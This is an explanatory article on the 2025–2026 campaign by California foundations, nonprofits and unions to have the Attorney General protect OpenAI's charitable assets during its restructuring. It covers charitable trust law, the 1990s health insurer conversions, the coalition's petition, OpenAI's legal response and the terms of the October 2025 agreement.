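# The California nonprofit and philanthropy campaign over OpenAI's charitable assets

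## OpenAI's nonprofit, the Attorney General's power over charities, and the coalition

In 2025 a coalition of California foundations, nonprofits and labor groups asked the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to halt the restructuring of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The coalition wanted the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fully valued and transferred to independent charities. In October 2025 Bonta instead signed an agreement that let a revised restructuring go ahead with the nonprofit in formal control. In 2026 the coalition, by then called EyesOnOpenAI, asked him to revisit the agreement.

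### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI, Inc. They incorporated it in Delaware but ran it from California, where it registered to do business in January 2016 and joined the Attorney General's registry of charities in 2017. Its founding certificate, excerpted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. The certificate also "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to that purpose and barred its income and assets from ever benefiting a director, an officer or any private person. In 2020 the nonprofit rewrote the purpose clause to commit itself to ensuring that artificial general intelligence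 (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI's backers promised $1 billion at the start. It is unclear how much of that arrived, but Musk gave about $45 million over five years. Donations did not come close to paying for the research, so in March 2019 OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and moved most of the staff, research and computing resources into it. Under what they called a "capped-profit" structure, investors and employees could collect returns up to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million stake could pay out $1 billion before the nonprofit received anything from it.

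According to the coalition, this arrangement was lawful because the nonprofit kept control. Federal courts have accepted that a charity may put its property into a venture with private investors if the charity stays in charge, and the nonprofit's board remained legally in charge of OpenAI LP. How much control the board had in practice became a public question in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive for lack of candor. Most of the employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion, pressed for his return. Within days Altman was back and several directors were gone.

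A year later investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports that the coalition cited, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. On 27 December 2024 the company announced that it planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

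Under that plan the nonprofit would have become richer but much less powerful, going from a parent that could overrule the business to one of its shareholders. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, a news report from January 2025, noted that OpenAI had stopped short of announcing a transfer of control to the for-profit. That is a fair point about the wording, but it is hard to see what control the nonprofit would have kept over a company that ran and controlled itself, and the coalition took the announcement literally.

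### Charitable trusts and who enforces them

A charitable trust ordinarily arises when someone gives property to trustees for a public purpose. California courts apply the same idea to charities organized as corporations. When such a corporation accepts property, courts treat its stated purposes as if a donor had written them into the gift. The charity owns the property but may not use it for private profit or even for a different good cause. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a corporation that had run a hospital for many years wanted to spend its assets on medical clinics. The appeals court refused to allow this, saying that the desirability of the clinics was irrelevant because the corporation held its assets for running a hospital.

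This strictness helped the coalition argue that OpenAI's investors had no claim on the nonprofit's property. It also implies that any charity that took over that property would have to spend it on safe and beneficial AI, not on housing or clinics.

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and its beneficiaries are too numerous and ill-defined to do so (OpenAI's are all of humanity). Enforcing the rule therefore falls to the state's Attorney General, whom the California Supreme Court described in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) as overseeing charities on the public's behalf. This role is also set out in the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which begins at section 12580 of the California Government Code. Section 12598 gives the Attorney General "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting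 their assets. Section 12588 allows the Attorney General to investigate a charity's transactions and to order people to testify under oath and hand over their books and papers, and section 12591 adds the power to go to court. These powers add to those the office already had under common law.

OpenAI's Delaware incorporation complicates matters somewhat. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation is incorporated governs its internal business, so that directors do not face conflicting rules in every state where they operate. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a California court recognized a limit to the doctrine where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The coalition argued that Delaware law governs how OpenAI's nonprofit adopts bylaws and holds meetings, but that California law protects its property because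 the nonprofit has always had its headquarters and built up its assets in California. The Act supports this position because its definition of a charitable corporation includes out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California.

The California Attorney General's authority over OpenAI's nonprofit no longer appears to be contested. The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which OpenAI signed, recites the Attorney General's authority over out-of-state nonprofits "such as" OpenAI's. That authority is not exclusive. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization for more than a year. She issued a separate statement of no objection.

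The people who ask the Attorney General to use these powers do not hold them themselves. Any member of the public can submit a complaint about a charity to the Attorney General's office, and the coalition submitted a long, carefully argued petition this way in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) called the petition a formal step that "would obligate a response," but named no legal basis for the obligation. Even if Bonta had to respond, he did not have to sue, because under the statute he "may" investigate and "may" institute proceedings. California courts have described a duty to protect charitable assets, and the coalition relied on that language, but the duty does not settle whether he should sue, negotiate or accept what the charity proposes.

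Bonta also did not need a petition to begin an inquiry. The Markup reported that a deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, had already written to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 to ask about its restructuring plan, its asset transfers and the value of its assets, citing the "irrevocably dedicated" clause. The coalition could add evidence, legal argument and public attention, and propose a specific remedy for Bonta to adopt.

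### The health insurers of the 1990s

The remedy came from California's history. In the 1980s and 1990s, many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers across the United States became for-profit companies, and state regulators had to decide what should happen to the wealth these organizations had built up as charities.

Critics of OpenAI most often cite the case of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer. In January 1993, Blue Cross transferred most of its managed-care business (health plans that send members to a network of contracted doctors and hospitals) to a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint. The Attorney General's office and the Department of Corporations, which then regulated such plans, pressed Blue Cross to compensate the public, and it eventually agreed to endow two new foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The San Francisco Foundation's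 *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) values the stock and cash the foundations received at more than $3 billion.

Much like OpenAI, Blue Cross first put its valuable operations into a for-profit subsidiary under a nonprofit parent. Regulators decided that keeping the nonprofit was not enough, and required Blue Cross to transfer the value of those operations to foundations outside the corporate family, with their own boards. Such foundations are called conversion foundations.

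HealthNet, another large California health insurer, went through a similar process. When it became a for-profit company, it had to set up The California Wellness Foundation, which it endowed with $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company's stock, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025). A foundation with that much stock in a company depends heavily on how the company does, so the health conversions did not, at least at first, cut the financial tie between charity and business. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) that those fights established two principles: charitable assets belong to the public and not to founders or executives, and independent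 governance must protect them. HealthNet's conversion left a charity holding a great deal of company stock, as OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have, but the two differed on independent governance, specifically who would sit on the charity's board and who would check the price.

The coalition cited an estimate in the journal *Health Affairs* that conversions nationwide had produced more than 60 foundations by 1997, with about $10 billion in total. In 1996, California's legislature wrote the practice into law for the health sector with AB 3101, which requires public input, an independent assessment of the assets' fair market value and the Attorney General's written consent before a nonprofit health conversion can proceed.

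AB 3101 does not cover OpenAI, which is not a health provider. The coalition was in effect asking Bonta to do by choice for an AI company what the statute would have required him to do for a hospital. Another bill, AB 501, would have blocked OpenAI's conversion outright, but KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported in April 2025 that it now dealt with aircraft liens. The office of Assemblymember Diane Papan said that such a complex policy needed more time. OpenAI rejected the comparison with the health insurers.

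Two of the three California foundations that came out of the Blue Cross and HealthNet conversions, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, joined the campaign and signed the petition. Richard Tate, who runs The California Wellness Foundation, said in the press release that accompanied the petition, the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, that his foundation owed its existence to attorneys general who had acted in the 1990s. The two foundations showed that the remedy could work. They were also existing charities of roughly the type that the petition proposed should receive OpenAI's assets, although it named no recipients.

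### The coalition and its January 2025 letter

Two organizations led the effort. The San Francisco Foundation, under its chief executive Fred Blackwell, is one of the country's largest community foundations, meaning that it pools money from many donors and makes grants in one region, the Bay Area. LatinoProsperity, under Orson Aguilar, is a national advocacy group that works to close the wealth gap facing Latino families. On 29 January 2025, they and 25 others sent Bonta their first joint letter. The signatories were mostly grantmakers (the James Irvine Foundation, the Weingart Foundation, the California Community Foundation, Omidyar Network) and nonprofits of the kind they fund, such as the Asian Law Caucus, PICO California and TechEquity.

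In the San Francisco Foundation's January letter, the coalition asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's past conduct as well as its plans. It also asked him to seek a court order against the restructuring, which it said should go forward only with an independent valuation and governance free of any profit motive. The signatories requested a meeting and said that a formal complaint would follow, which became the petition of 9 April. The coalition valued the nonprofit itself at up to $157 billion, but that was the price investors had put on the whole business, in which Microsoft and others held large claims. Nobody outside had established the nonprofit's share.

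Some accounts place the coalition's start earlier. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, a CalMatters story that LAist republished in October 2025, says the coalition had been arguing its case to attorneys general "for more than a year," which would mean since before October 2024. The first page of the January letter is dated 29 January 2024, but this is a mistake, because the later pages are dated 2025 and the letter discusses OpenAI's December 2024 announcement. The signatories also introduce themselves to Bonta in the letter and describe a forthcoming complaint, which would be odd if they had been writing to him for months.

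Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy organization that signed neither the January letter nor the petition, wrote to Attorney General Bonta in 2024. Its fourth letter, dated 30 September, described Blue Cross of California as perhaps the key precedent (Public Citizen, 2024). Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, wrote in December. The earliest coalition letter on record is from January 2025, though members may well have been talking among themselves by December 2024, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy traces the pressure campaign loosely to the period after Altman's brief dismissal. Bonta's inquiry began before the coalition's letter. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), dated 28 October 2025, he said it had lasted a year and a half, which puts its start in the spring of 2024.

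Between January and April the coalition roughly doubled in size. Tenant, criminal justice and digital rights groups joined, as did unions including the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the Western States Council of the United Food and Commercial Workers, and United Domestic Workers. Four of the January signatories, including the Weingart Foundation and the Latino Community Foundation, do not appear on the petition.

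Published counts of the coalition's membership differ, mostly because of rounding. The coalition's April 2025 press release cited "more than fifty" organizations, and Bloomberg Law reported about 60 on the day of filing. The signature list on the San Francisco Foundation's petition has 62 entries, three of them duplicates, so 59 is the best figure for that date. By 4 August 2025, when Encode (2025), a youth-led AI advocacy group, referred to the "newly-named" EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition had more than 60 members, and the press used the same figure in October 2025 and January 2026. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release from May 2026, has "over 50" in its first paragraph and "more than 60" in its last.

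Organizations concerned with housing, wages and schools challenged OpenAI's corporate structure partly because of the harm they said AI might do in the poorer communities they serve. But the argument they returned to most often concerned the nonprofit sector itself. Nonprofits depend on the public giving up tax revenue, and donors giving money, on the understanding that what they give stays charitable. Aguilar warned in January 2025 that failing to hold OpenAI to that understanding could jeopardize "the integrity and stability of nonprofits" generally, since other founders could start as charities, collect the tax advantages and goodwill, and convert once there was money to be made.

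This also explains why the coalition's position was narrower than that of many of OpenAI's critics. Blackwell told KQED that the coalition wanted a proper accounting of the assets and "an independent entity that comes out the other end." He said it did not oppose conversions as such or judge whether AI was good or bad.

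## What the April 2025 petition argued and how OpenAI answered

The coalition filed its petition with Bonta on 9 April 2025. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. Two law firms, Jenner & Block and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, answered for OpenAI on 15 May in a 13-page letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The lawyers were therefore defending a different restructuring from the one the coalition had attacked. They did not address some of the petition's arguments, partly because a federal court was already considering them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

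### Whether OpenAI diverted charitable assets

The coalition mainly charged that OpenAI had let charitable property pass into private hands, starting with the transfer of March 2019. According to the San Francisco Foundation's petition, the nonprofit by then had a research team, almost $50 million in donations and grants from 2018 alone, and inventions such as GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The coalition conceded that the transfer was technically acceptable while the nonprofit kept control, but it distrusted the terms and said OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the Attorney General under section 5913 of the Corporations Code. According to press accounts, Microsoft later obtained 75 percent of the profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then 49 percent up to a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit would get 2 percent. The coalition asked Bonta to find out whether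 the parties had bargained at arm's length and how much of the business the nonprofit still owned.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit had received fair value for its assets. It took a capped equity stake in the subsidiary, plus the right to everything above the investors' caps, and the board had commissioned an independent valuation to set the size of the stake. The lawyers added that donations could never have paid for the research, because GPT-3, from 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018. If the price was fair, much of the complaint about 2019 fails, because the sale left the charity no poorer. But the lawyers gave neither the valuation figure nor the appraiser's name, so the coalition could not check the claim, though Bonta's office could demand the documents. The lawyers also said OpenAI had reported the change to the Attorney General,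 citing a registration renewal from November 2020, some twenty months after the transfer.

The two sides disagreed about what the nonprofit's property is. OpenAI considered it mainly the equity, which the coalition had not alleged anyone had taken. On this view, the technology stopped being the charity's own property when the charity exchanged it for a stake in the company that now sells it. The coalition counted the technology, the staff and the right to direct them as well, and thought the 2019 arrangement was lawful only as long as the nonprofit was actually in charge. OpenAI's lawyers also objected that the cases the coalition cited were nothing like OpenAI's. One concerned telemarketing "boiler rooms", and in another, *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), a charity had allegedly given its property to its own members. The coalition had cited these cases for the general rule that a charity's assets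 stay charitable, which does not require similar facts, but the difference between a gift and a sale still matters a good deal here.

The coalition then turned to November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman but could not prevent his return. The petition listed the directors' reasons: Altman had misled them about safety processes and had not told them that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments. It also said that they learned about the full release of GPT-2 from Twitter, but this is a mistake, as the article it cites is about ChatGPT. The episode mattered legally because, if investors and staff could overrule the board on who ran the company, the board had lost the control that alone had made the 2019 transfer acceptable.

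OpenAI answered that the nonprofit had come out of the crisis stronger, with five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. It said Microsoft had never controlled the nonprofit and had held only a nonvoting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. OpenAI's lawyers also called it outrageous to suggest that employees had backed Altman for the money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting him called this denial "a blatant lie" in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an Obsolete article by Garrison Lovely, the journalist who first reported OpenAI's reply. The former employee said that staff were about to sell shares in a tender offer and that some had millions of dollars at stake, but also recalled that many signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. This account makes their motives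 more complicated than the coalition allowed. The lawyers described a better board but did not explain why it would be more likely to succeed if it tried to dismiss Altman again.

OpenAI did not answer the argument about the nonprofit's change of purpose in 2020. The original certificate said OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning it would try to publish the technology for anyone to use. The 2020 version refers instead to distributing the technology. The coalition noted that the change came soon after the partnership with Microsoft began, and that Microsoft got the exclusive ability to offer OpenAI's technology as a commercial service. It argued that OpenAI could not lawfully use what donors had given under the old clause, or the products built with it, for the new purpose. Even unanswered, this is not a strong claim. The old clause promised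 only to "seek" to open-source, and only "when applicable". The coalition itself granted that there are serious arguments against open-source AI, and its case for a profit motive rested largely on the timing of the change.

The last and most urgent part of the charge concerned the December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control. The coalition wrote that every decision that mattered would pass to directors with no duty to the public. It claimed that the law merely permits a public benefit corporation to pursue public benefits, but the Delaware statute quoted in the petition's own footnote requires directors to balance interests. The coalition's argument about enforcement was stronger. Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue over the balancing, so an attorney general cannot, and under the statute directors owe the public no duty regarding it.

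OpenAI replied that it was "just not true" that it meant to eliminate the nonprofit's control. It said the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time and for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. Obsolete observed that OpenAI was faulting the coalition for accurately describing the plan as it stood at the time. OpenAI changed the plan 26 days after the filing.

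The new plan was a real concession, but it did not fully restore the old arrangement. The existing subsidiary's operating agreement puts the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, but the PBC's directors, the lawyers acknowledged, would have to balance the two. The nonprofit could fire a director who favored profit too heavily, but that director would not necessarily have broken any duty. Lovely added that legal scholars could not find a case in which a court held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its public benefit.

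### Tax-exempt status

Federal law exempts a charity from tax if it operates exclusively for charitable purposes and does not pass earnings to insiders, a practice called private inurement. The coalition argued in the petition that OpenAI failed both tests, relying mostly on OpenAI's terms with Microsoft. It compared OpenAI to the charity in *est of Hawaii v. Commissioner* (1979), which lost its exemption because, in the Tax Court's words, it "was simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations".

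OpenAI answered that charities often work through for-profit companies, and that the resulting benefits to staff and investors are not inurement. It cited Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where a nonprofit foundation controls a for-profit corporation that has struck deals with Google and Yahoo. The comparison shows that the basic structure is lawful, which the coalition had largely conceded, but it is weaker support for OpenAI's claim about inurement. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of its corporation, and Google and Yahoo were customers who paid for search traffic, while OpenAI's outside investors held claims on most of its profits for years to come.

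OpenAI's better argument was that tax-exempt status was a matter for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and it could quote Bonta's own office in support. In April 2025 the office had refused Musk "relator status", meaning permission to sue OpenAI in the name of the State of California. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reported that the office pointed to Musk's apparent personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets through xAI, a competing company. The office also wrote in the refusal that tax-exempt status was for the IRS to determine. The coalition had tried to avoid this objection by offering the federal cases as a "road map" for applying California's own charity law. But used that way, the tax argument mostly restates the diversion claim, and it is hard to see what Bonta could have done with it separately.

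### The remedy and the $97.4 billion floor

The coalition asked Bonta to investigate, with a forensic accounting of everything the nonprofit had received, spent, invested and developed. It then wanted him to sue to stop the restructuring until he had resolved all concerns about assets, control and purpose. It said any valuation must include the nonprofit's existing right to control OpenAI and come to at least $97.4 billion. It also wanted all the charitable assets to go to new or existing charities "fully independent of OpenAI", with strong boards and a record showing that they could carry out the nonprofit's purposes.

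The instruction to count control matters because shares that carry control of a company sell for more than those that do not. In Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, Lovely put this "control premium" at 20 to 30 percent in ordinary cases and as much as 70 percent of a company's value in extreme ones. With OpenAI valued at $300 billion, those percentages would make the nonprofit's control worth between $60 billion and $210 billion. This range is too wide to serve as a valuation, but it shows how much the nonprofit could lose if OpenAI's advisers priced its economic interest and ignored its control.

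The $97.4 billion figure came from a bid that Musk and a group of investors made for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, which Altman rejected at once. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), told Fortune (2025) that simply making the bid "sets a floor." She said OpenAI might pay the nonprofit less, but would then have to explain why the assets were worth less or why its own offer was better. The coalition went further and treated the figure as a hard minimum.

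OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham from a competitor who wanted to disrupt its fundraising, and said it was irrelevant because nobody was buying control. There was reason for suspicion, since Musk's lawyers had said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. The bid was also conditional. According to Fortune (2025), the four-page letter of intent required access to OpenAI's books, staff and facilities, and set a three-month deadline, which had passed by the time OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta. An offer like this is some evidence of value, and Chan Loui's modest version of the point seems right, but the offer is weak support for a minimum that a regulator should impose.

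The coalition used a much larger number in public. The headline of Economic Security Project's press release about the petition, *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025), puts the charitable assets at "up to $300 billion", and in the text Blackwell refers to "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets". That was investors' valuation of the whole company in the funding round SoftBank led in March 2025, and Microsoft, other investors and employees also had claims on that value. Musk's bid for the nonprofit's holdings was about a third as much. The coalition had made the same mistake in January. It asked for the smaller amount in the petition, where the number would have had legal consequences.

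On the proposed transfer to independent charities, OpenAI's lawyers said only that the legal claims were unfounded and so the remedy was too. They told Bonta that the existing nonprofit would remain and potentially become the best-resourced charity in history, with a commission to advise it on its giving. Some of the members OpenAI chose for the commission had led foundations that supported the campaign: Robert Ross had run The California Endowment, which signed the petition, and Monica Lozano had chaired the Weingart Foundation, which signed the January letter. The commission could make recommendations but had no say over the nonprofit's board or shares.

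OpenAI also wrote directly to the coalition's members and offered a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". Its lawyers meanwhile told Bonta that the coalition's positions echoed those of competitors who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall. Orson Aguilar forwarded both messages to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was now implying the coalition worked with Musk.

### Whether there was a conversion at all

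OpenAI's most general objection was that the coalition had misread the transaction. Its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's existing for-profit subsidiary was changing from one corporate form to another, and that the nonprofit itself was not becoming a for-profit company. The health insurers of the 1990s were therefore the wrong comparison, they argued. They added that the state had acted against those insurers under specific statutes, and cited section 5914 of the Corporations Code, part of the 1996 law on health conversions.

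They were right that the 1996 law does not apply to OpenAI, but the coalition had not relied on it in the petition. The coalition based its case on the Attorney General's general power over charities and cited the insurers to show what earlier regulators had achieved. The law also came three years after the Blue Cross transfer. The broader point has some merit, because a state agency regulated health plans and could put pressure on them in ways that no agency could on an AI company. The argument about the word "conversion" is weaker, because Blue Cross had also kept its nonprofit parent and regulators still made it pay.

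After OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May, the claim that it was about to strip the nonprofit of all control no longer applied, and neither did the main reason for an emergency lawsuit. The change did not affect the complaints about 2019, 2020 and November 2023, the tax argument, or the demand for an independent transfer. The coalition had based that demand on OpenAI's past conduct, arguing that the assets would not be safe while they stayed with people who had already misused them.

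The demand for a valuation still applied in part, although OpenAI's lawyers said it presupposed a change of control that would not happen. The nonprofit was going to exchange its existing economic interests for shares in the PBC. Those interests included its right to all profits above the investors' caps. Obsolete reported that the new plan would remove the caps, so somebody had to decide how many shares that right was worth.

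After the announcement, the coalition renewed its call for an investigation, and Blackwell urged OpenAI to move its charitable assets to "an independent public trust completely separate from any for-profit interests", according to an Associated Press story excerpted in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*. Coalition members met Bonta in May and sent an urgent letter in June, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. They now argued that control by the nonprofit meant little if the same people sat on both boards.

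### Money or control

On 17 April 2025, eight days after the petition, a separate group of more than 30 people wrote to Bonta and to Jennings in Delaware with a different focus. The signatories of their open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), include ten former OpenAI employees, law professors and three Nobel laureates, one of them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. (Some press reports gave the number of former employees as nine. An Associated Press story in Newsday has the correct number, listing Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser, and nine others.) Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, noted that the coalition focused on a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up, while this group focused on whether it should give up control at all.

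The former employees argued that controlling one of the few companies that might build artificial general intelligence directly served the nonprofit's stated purpose, and that no sum of money could buy the same influence elsewhere. They compared giving up that control to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They also thought the nonprofit might get nothing for its control, because the December plan gave it shares only in exchange for its existing economic interest. They asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in charge, preserve the caps on profits, and ensure the board had the independence, staff and information to stand up to management.

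The coalition doubted that any of this could work inside OpenAI. It said the nonprofit had full legal control in November 2023 and still lost to people with money at stake. It argued that control the board cannot use does nothing for the public, and that a separate charity with its own directors and tens of billions of dollars could at least act.

Selling control looks like a bad bargain at almost any price if the nonprofit's board could be repaired. Otherwise, the nonprofit's control existed mainly on paper, and $97.4 billion would have been a good price for it. Not for Private Gain acknowledged that the existing safeguards had failed to stop management from trying to remove them, and suggested that the attorneys general might need to remove directors. Lovely wrote in Obsolete that he could think of one sale that might satisfy the nonprofit's mission. It would create a truly independent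 charity with $150 billion that lobbied for binding safeguards on all advanced AI, since other companies could overtake OpenAI.

The two positions may also have been closer than they looked, because the coalition was unclear about what it wanted transferred. In the petition, it counted the right to control OpenAI among the charitable assets and asked for all of them to be transferred. Read literally, this would put an independent charity in charge of OpenAI, which is close to what the former employees wanted. In the Economic Security Project's press release, however, the coalition asked Bonta to have OpenAI transfer the "assessed value" of the assets, which sounds like money or stock but not control.

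OpenAI's announcement of 5 May conceded some of what the former employees wanted but almost nothing the coalition wanted. The former employees' group was still dissatisfied. Tyler Whitmer, one of the letter's main authors, told Obsolete that the power to hire and fire the PBC's directors was "a far cry" from the direct control the nonprofit had, and that enforcement of the mission would shift from the attorneys general to self-interested shareholders. The coalition objected that the assets would stay with the board that it said had failed to protect them.

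## What the October 2025 agreement gave the coalition, and how far its pressure counted

### From the change of plan to the agreement

OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. It said the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In an accompanying letter, Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI would also replace its capped-profit structure with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The nonprofit would become a large shareholder, and independent financial advisers would support the size of its stake. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate the field, but not now that there were many companies. Competition may well have made profits above the caps less likely, but any such profits would have gone to the nonprofit.

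Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation said he was glad OpenAI was responding to questions. In a statement excerpted by the foundation, he added that the announcement did not address "the fundamental problem", the nonprofit's independence from profit-seeking. The coalition raised this objection with Bonta at its May meeting and in its June letter, which asked him to investigate the nonprofit's structure.

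The petition had asked for all the charitable assets, but the coalition's request had changed somewhat by then. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, it wanted the nonprofit's assets "unrelated to its commercial operations" valued and moved to a new, independent nonprofit. A transparent process would select the new board, which would also have authority to monitor OpenAI's business. The narrower wording seems to leave little to transfer, since nearly all of the nonprofit's wealth was its interest in the business.

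Meanwhile, OpenAI was setting up its own channel to California's nonprofits. On 15 April, six days after the petition, it named the members of a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. Besides Robert Ross and Monica Lozano, they included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Jack Oliver, a former co-chairman of the anti-poverty ONE Campaign. OpenAI had probably begun recruiting before the petition arrived, because six days is very little time to recruit people this prominent. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global officer, wrote that the directors would use the commission's advice to decide by the end of the year how the nonprofit should develop.

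The commission asked many organizations how the nonprofit could help in areas like health, education and public services. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that it had contacted every petitioner. The consultation was real, but it covered how the nonprofit should spend its money, not the coalition's complaint about who should hold that money.

By September OpenAI was proposing to give the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion. Advocates and leading philanthropies urged both attorneys general to reject the offer, according to a San Francisco Examiner story excerpted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Why advocates say OpenAI’s $100B nonprofit plan is a bad deal* (2025). Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI's nonprofit and business had together functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. If that is right, a larger stake would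 not solve the problem, because the people who let the business take over would still hold the shares.

The attorneys general also had a worry of their own, ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers. That month they met OpenAI's legal team in Delaware and then warned the company of "serious concerns" on the subject, as WHYY reported in *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. OpenAI gave formal notice of the restructuring on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed the agreement on 27 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day.

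### The terms of the agreement

The petition's demands compare as follows with the terms of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Numbers in parentheses are its paragraphs.

| The petition's demand | The 2025 agreement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the restructuring until Bonta has resolved all concerns about assets, control and purpose | The Attorney General "shall not object" (22) | Refused, though OpenAI had already dropped its December 2024 plan |
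| A full accounting of what the nonprofit received, spent, invested and developed | No such term; the PBC must report publicly each year on progress toward its mission (17) | Refused |
| A valuation that counts control and comes to at least $97.4 billion | No valuation; Bonta relied on a representation that the deal was financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit (22) | Not met, though the stake exceeded the minimum |
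| Transfer of all charitable assets to independent charities | No transfer; the nonprofit's board decides whether ever to give up its controlling shares (2) | Refused |
| A strong board independent of OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee's chair (10) and, within a year, one more director (14) serve only on the nonprofit's board | Met in small part |

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, called Class N. While it holds them, it alone appoints the PBC's directors (2). The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create other shares that can vote for directors (7). The nonprofit can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain, the group behind the former employees' open letter, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can dismiss directors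 too, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

The strongest terms concern safety and security. On these matters, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, which they would usually weigh as well (8). The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions in this area (9). Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a PBC director but can attend all of the PBC's board meetings (10). The committee can halt a model's release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds (11). If it did, the PBC's directors could not lawfully resist on the ground that the delay would cost money.

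The agreement defines the committee's authority partly by reference to a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not published the resolution, and Not For Private Gain asked the company to release it.

The terms on independence are much weaker. Two directors without a seat at the PBC are a small minority on a nonprofit board of about eight, the number of independent directors OpenAI's lawyers had listed in May. The others must take annual training on the separate duties they owe to each board (21). The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside counsel provide this training, so the company helps to train the people who are supposed to oversee it.

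Bonta also secured the right to at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of the PBC's mission, a weakening of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California (19). He can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense (20). He has no veto under this provision, so if he objected and OpenAI went ahead anyway, he would have to go to court.

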